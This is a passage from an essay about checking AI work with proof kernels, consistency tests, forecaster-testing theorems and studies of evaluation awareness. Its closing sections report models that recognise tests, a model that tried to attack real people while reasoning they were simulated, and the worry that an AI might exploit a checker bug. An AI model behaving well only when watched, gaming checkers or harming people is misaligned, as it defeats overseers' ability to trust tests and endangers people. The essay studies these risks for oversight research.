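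Some people worried that an AI system might look for a bug in the kernel when it could not find a proof. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen any AI agent try this without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). If one did, it would now have to fool several checkers at once, and anyone could rerun them.

### Which work has such a check?

Software can be proved correct if somebody can state precisely what the program should do. Amazon's cloud division uses the proof assistant Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean website, the developers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then compare the model's behaviour with that of the production code on many inputs. The proofs cover only the model, and the claim that the production code matches it depends on testing.

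Writing the statement to be proved is often the hard part. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and requires a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. They should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but nobody has a complete formal statement of "this assistant does what its users want".

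Timetables and explicit counterexamples to conjectures are also easy to check, but a diagnosis is not. A kernel could verify that a drug dose follows from a mathematical model of the body, but not that the patient's body fits the model. A forecast can be checked only after the event, which may be too late. Debate can reduce some larger questions to claims a judge can check, provided the judge is right about those claims.

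Legg's limit on proving that a predictor is powerful doesn't prevent these checks, because each one examines a single answer. They guarantee nothing about the system's next answer, or about what else it does while producing one. Even the files of an AI-written proof could contain harmful code, so the checkers of the Riemann proof worked on an exported copy that couldn't run anything.

### Answers that contradict each other

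When nobody can grade an answer, an overseer may still be able to compare it with other answers. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in 2023 as a way to evaluate superhuman systems. An overseer who can't tell how good a chess position is can still know that two positions must be equally good. For instance, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. If a chess program gives the two versions different values, at least one value is wrong.

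"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests whether a system's answers contradict one another. Leela Chess Zero usually gave equivalent chess positions similar values, but in a small number of cases the values were very different. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, although a record can only stay the same or improve. A language model deciding on bail would release a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. These models are old, and Graham and colleagues found that newer ones are more consistent on simple questions. But the method doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it can keep working when a system is far better than its overseer.

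When a system's forecasts contradict each other, we can measure how much error the contradiction adds. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 60 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of not winning. Whether she wins or loses, one forecast will have a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50 percent would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case. We therefore know before the election that the system could have done better, though we don't know which of its two forecasts is worse.

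In later work, Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a system's probabilities that a candidate will win and that she won't add up to 120%, a trader could sell a $1 ticket on each outcome at those prices, collecting $1.20 and paying out $1 whatever happens. They found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This makes consistency a useful indicator of accuracy before the outcomes are known, at least among systems whose developers haven't trained them to pass the checks.

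Consistent answers can be false. A forecaster who gives every day in the Sahara an independent 90 percent chance of rain will say 10 percent for a dry day and 81 percent for two wet days in a row. Her forecasts are wrong, but they never contradict each other, so the trader will find no inconsistency to exploit. Similarly, the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described could give a coherent account in which a diamond is still there after it is gone.

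Each check also detects only some kinds of error. Rotating a Go board would probably not have revealed KataGo's misjudgement of rings, because rotation leaves a ring intact. Comparing KataGo's estimates from one move to the next would have revealed the error, because the estimates collapsed just before the capture, but only in a game where somebody had built a ring.

### Can someone who knows nothing pass a test of expertise?

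If outcomes become known, an overseer can test a forecaster's predictions against them. Economists have studied what such a test can establish when the forecaster knows how it works and wants to pass, and their results are discouraging for certifying a single expert.

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. She chooses at random between nearby forecasts, such as 49 and 51 percent, using odds that depend on her past errors. A rule without randomness can't guarantee calibration, because it might rain exactly when her forecast is below 50 percent. As long as the weather can't depend on her random choice, her forecasts will be approximately calibrated.

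A test can fail to detect ignorance. For example, an expert might state each of ten horses' chances of winning a race, and fail the test if the horse she rated lowest wins. If she knows the true chances, she fails at most 10 percent of the time, because the least likely of ten horses has at most a 10 percent chance of winning. Someone who knows nothing about horses can pick one at random to rate lowest. Whichever horse wins, there is a 10 percent chance that she picked it, so she also fails only 10 percent of the time.

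In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that this is true of every test that has a fixed length and reliably passes people who know the truth. Suppose the tester observes n days of rain or sunshine, so there are finitely many possible records. The expert announces a theory that gives each record a probability, and the test specifies which records make each theory fail. Suppose also that anyone who announces the true probabilities passes at least 95 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are.

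We can treat the test as a game between the expert, who wants to pass, and nature, which picks the record to make her fail. Whatever odds nature uses to pick the record, an expert who knew them could announce them as her theory and pass at least 95 percent of the time, so she has a good reply to every strategy of nature.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player in a game of this kind loses nothing by going first if she can choose her move at random. His minimax theorem requires a finite number of moves, so we round the probabilities in the theories to many decimal places, which lowers the expert's chance of passing by as little as we like. It follows that a single lottery over theories passes about 95 percent of the time against every possible record. The expert needs to know the test to use this lottery, but doesn't need to know anything about the weather.

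One way the tester can avoid this problem is to assume something about the world. If she knows that every race has a favourite with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, she can fail anyone whose favourite loses. Real experts will pass at least 90 percent of the time, while someone who picks a favourite at random may pass only 10 percent. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the bad result comes from requiring the method to work in every possible situation.

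A test may also work because the lottery an ignorant forecaster would need for choosing forecasts that pass it is too hard to compute. A hundred days of rain or sunshine have about 10³⁰ possible records. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Vohra described a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can't always pass unless she can solve very hard computational problems.

In a simplified example, the data begin with the product of two huge primes and may later include the smaller one. A forecaster fails the test only if the smaller prime appears and she had given that a probability below one in a million. Someone who knows the true probabilities almost never fails, because events that unlikely almost never happen. But a forecaster who doesn't know them can be sure of passing only if she gives the correct prime a probability of at least one in a million. She could then find it by drawing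 a few million guesses from her own forecasts and checking each one by division, which would give her a fast way to factor huge numbers. The test works only against forecasters who can't factor such numbers quickly, and the overseer of a superhuman system may not know which problems the system can solve.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that comparing two experts avoids the problem if one of them knows the truth. Their test compares how much probability each expert gave to what actually happened. Suppose it rains on 16 of 20 days. An expert who said 80 percent every day gave this record about 47 times the probability given by one who said 50 percent. If the first expert's probabilities are the true ones, the ratio of the second expert's probability to hers averages at most 1, so it can reach 20 at most one time in twenty, whatever the second expert does. Over time, the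 test favors the informed expert unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good.

This supports comparing systems on the same questions instead of certifying each one separately. But if neither forecaster is informed, one may still win the test, and two AI models with the same systematic error will both look good when compared with each other.

### Tests that the system recognizes

These theorems concern forecasts, but a system can hide bad behaviour even more simply by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness.

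The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no sabotage by any of them. AISI also measured how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent.

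A model may recognize a test without saying so. When Souly and colleagues asked the Claude models to compare records, the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, but they did little better than chance with ordinary coding tasks in the same simulated setting. They probably recognized the test from the sabotage tasks themselves. This matters less if the same tasks would make a model equally suspicious in real use. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports similar results for newer models in 297 scenarios. None sabotaged the research spontaneously, but all could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

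By December 2026, models' awareness of being tested was far more visible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) warned that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI agents were weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages because it came from a different test, and the model may have considered the possibility without being convinced.

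A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose that before testing, an overseer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is bad. A bad system behaves well in every test it recognizes and misbehaves in 5 percent of the others, while a good one never misbehaves. The system then passes 100 tests:

| Tests a bad system would recognize | Its chance of passing all 100 | Chance that the system is bad after passing |
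|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 17% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 96% | 82% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If a bad system recognizes 17 percent of the tests, they are still very informative. At 96 percent, they barely change the overseer's opinion, and she would need about 2,500 tests to learn as much as from 100 unrecognized ones. If the system recognizes every test, no number of tests will help.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real, since a model that makes this excuse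 in a test may also make it outside one.

The table assumes the worst about how a bad system uses its awareness of being tested. To replace that assumption, developers would have to measure how much the awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic has looked for signs of this awareness in models' internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.
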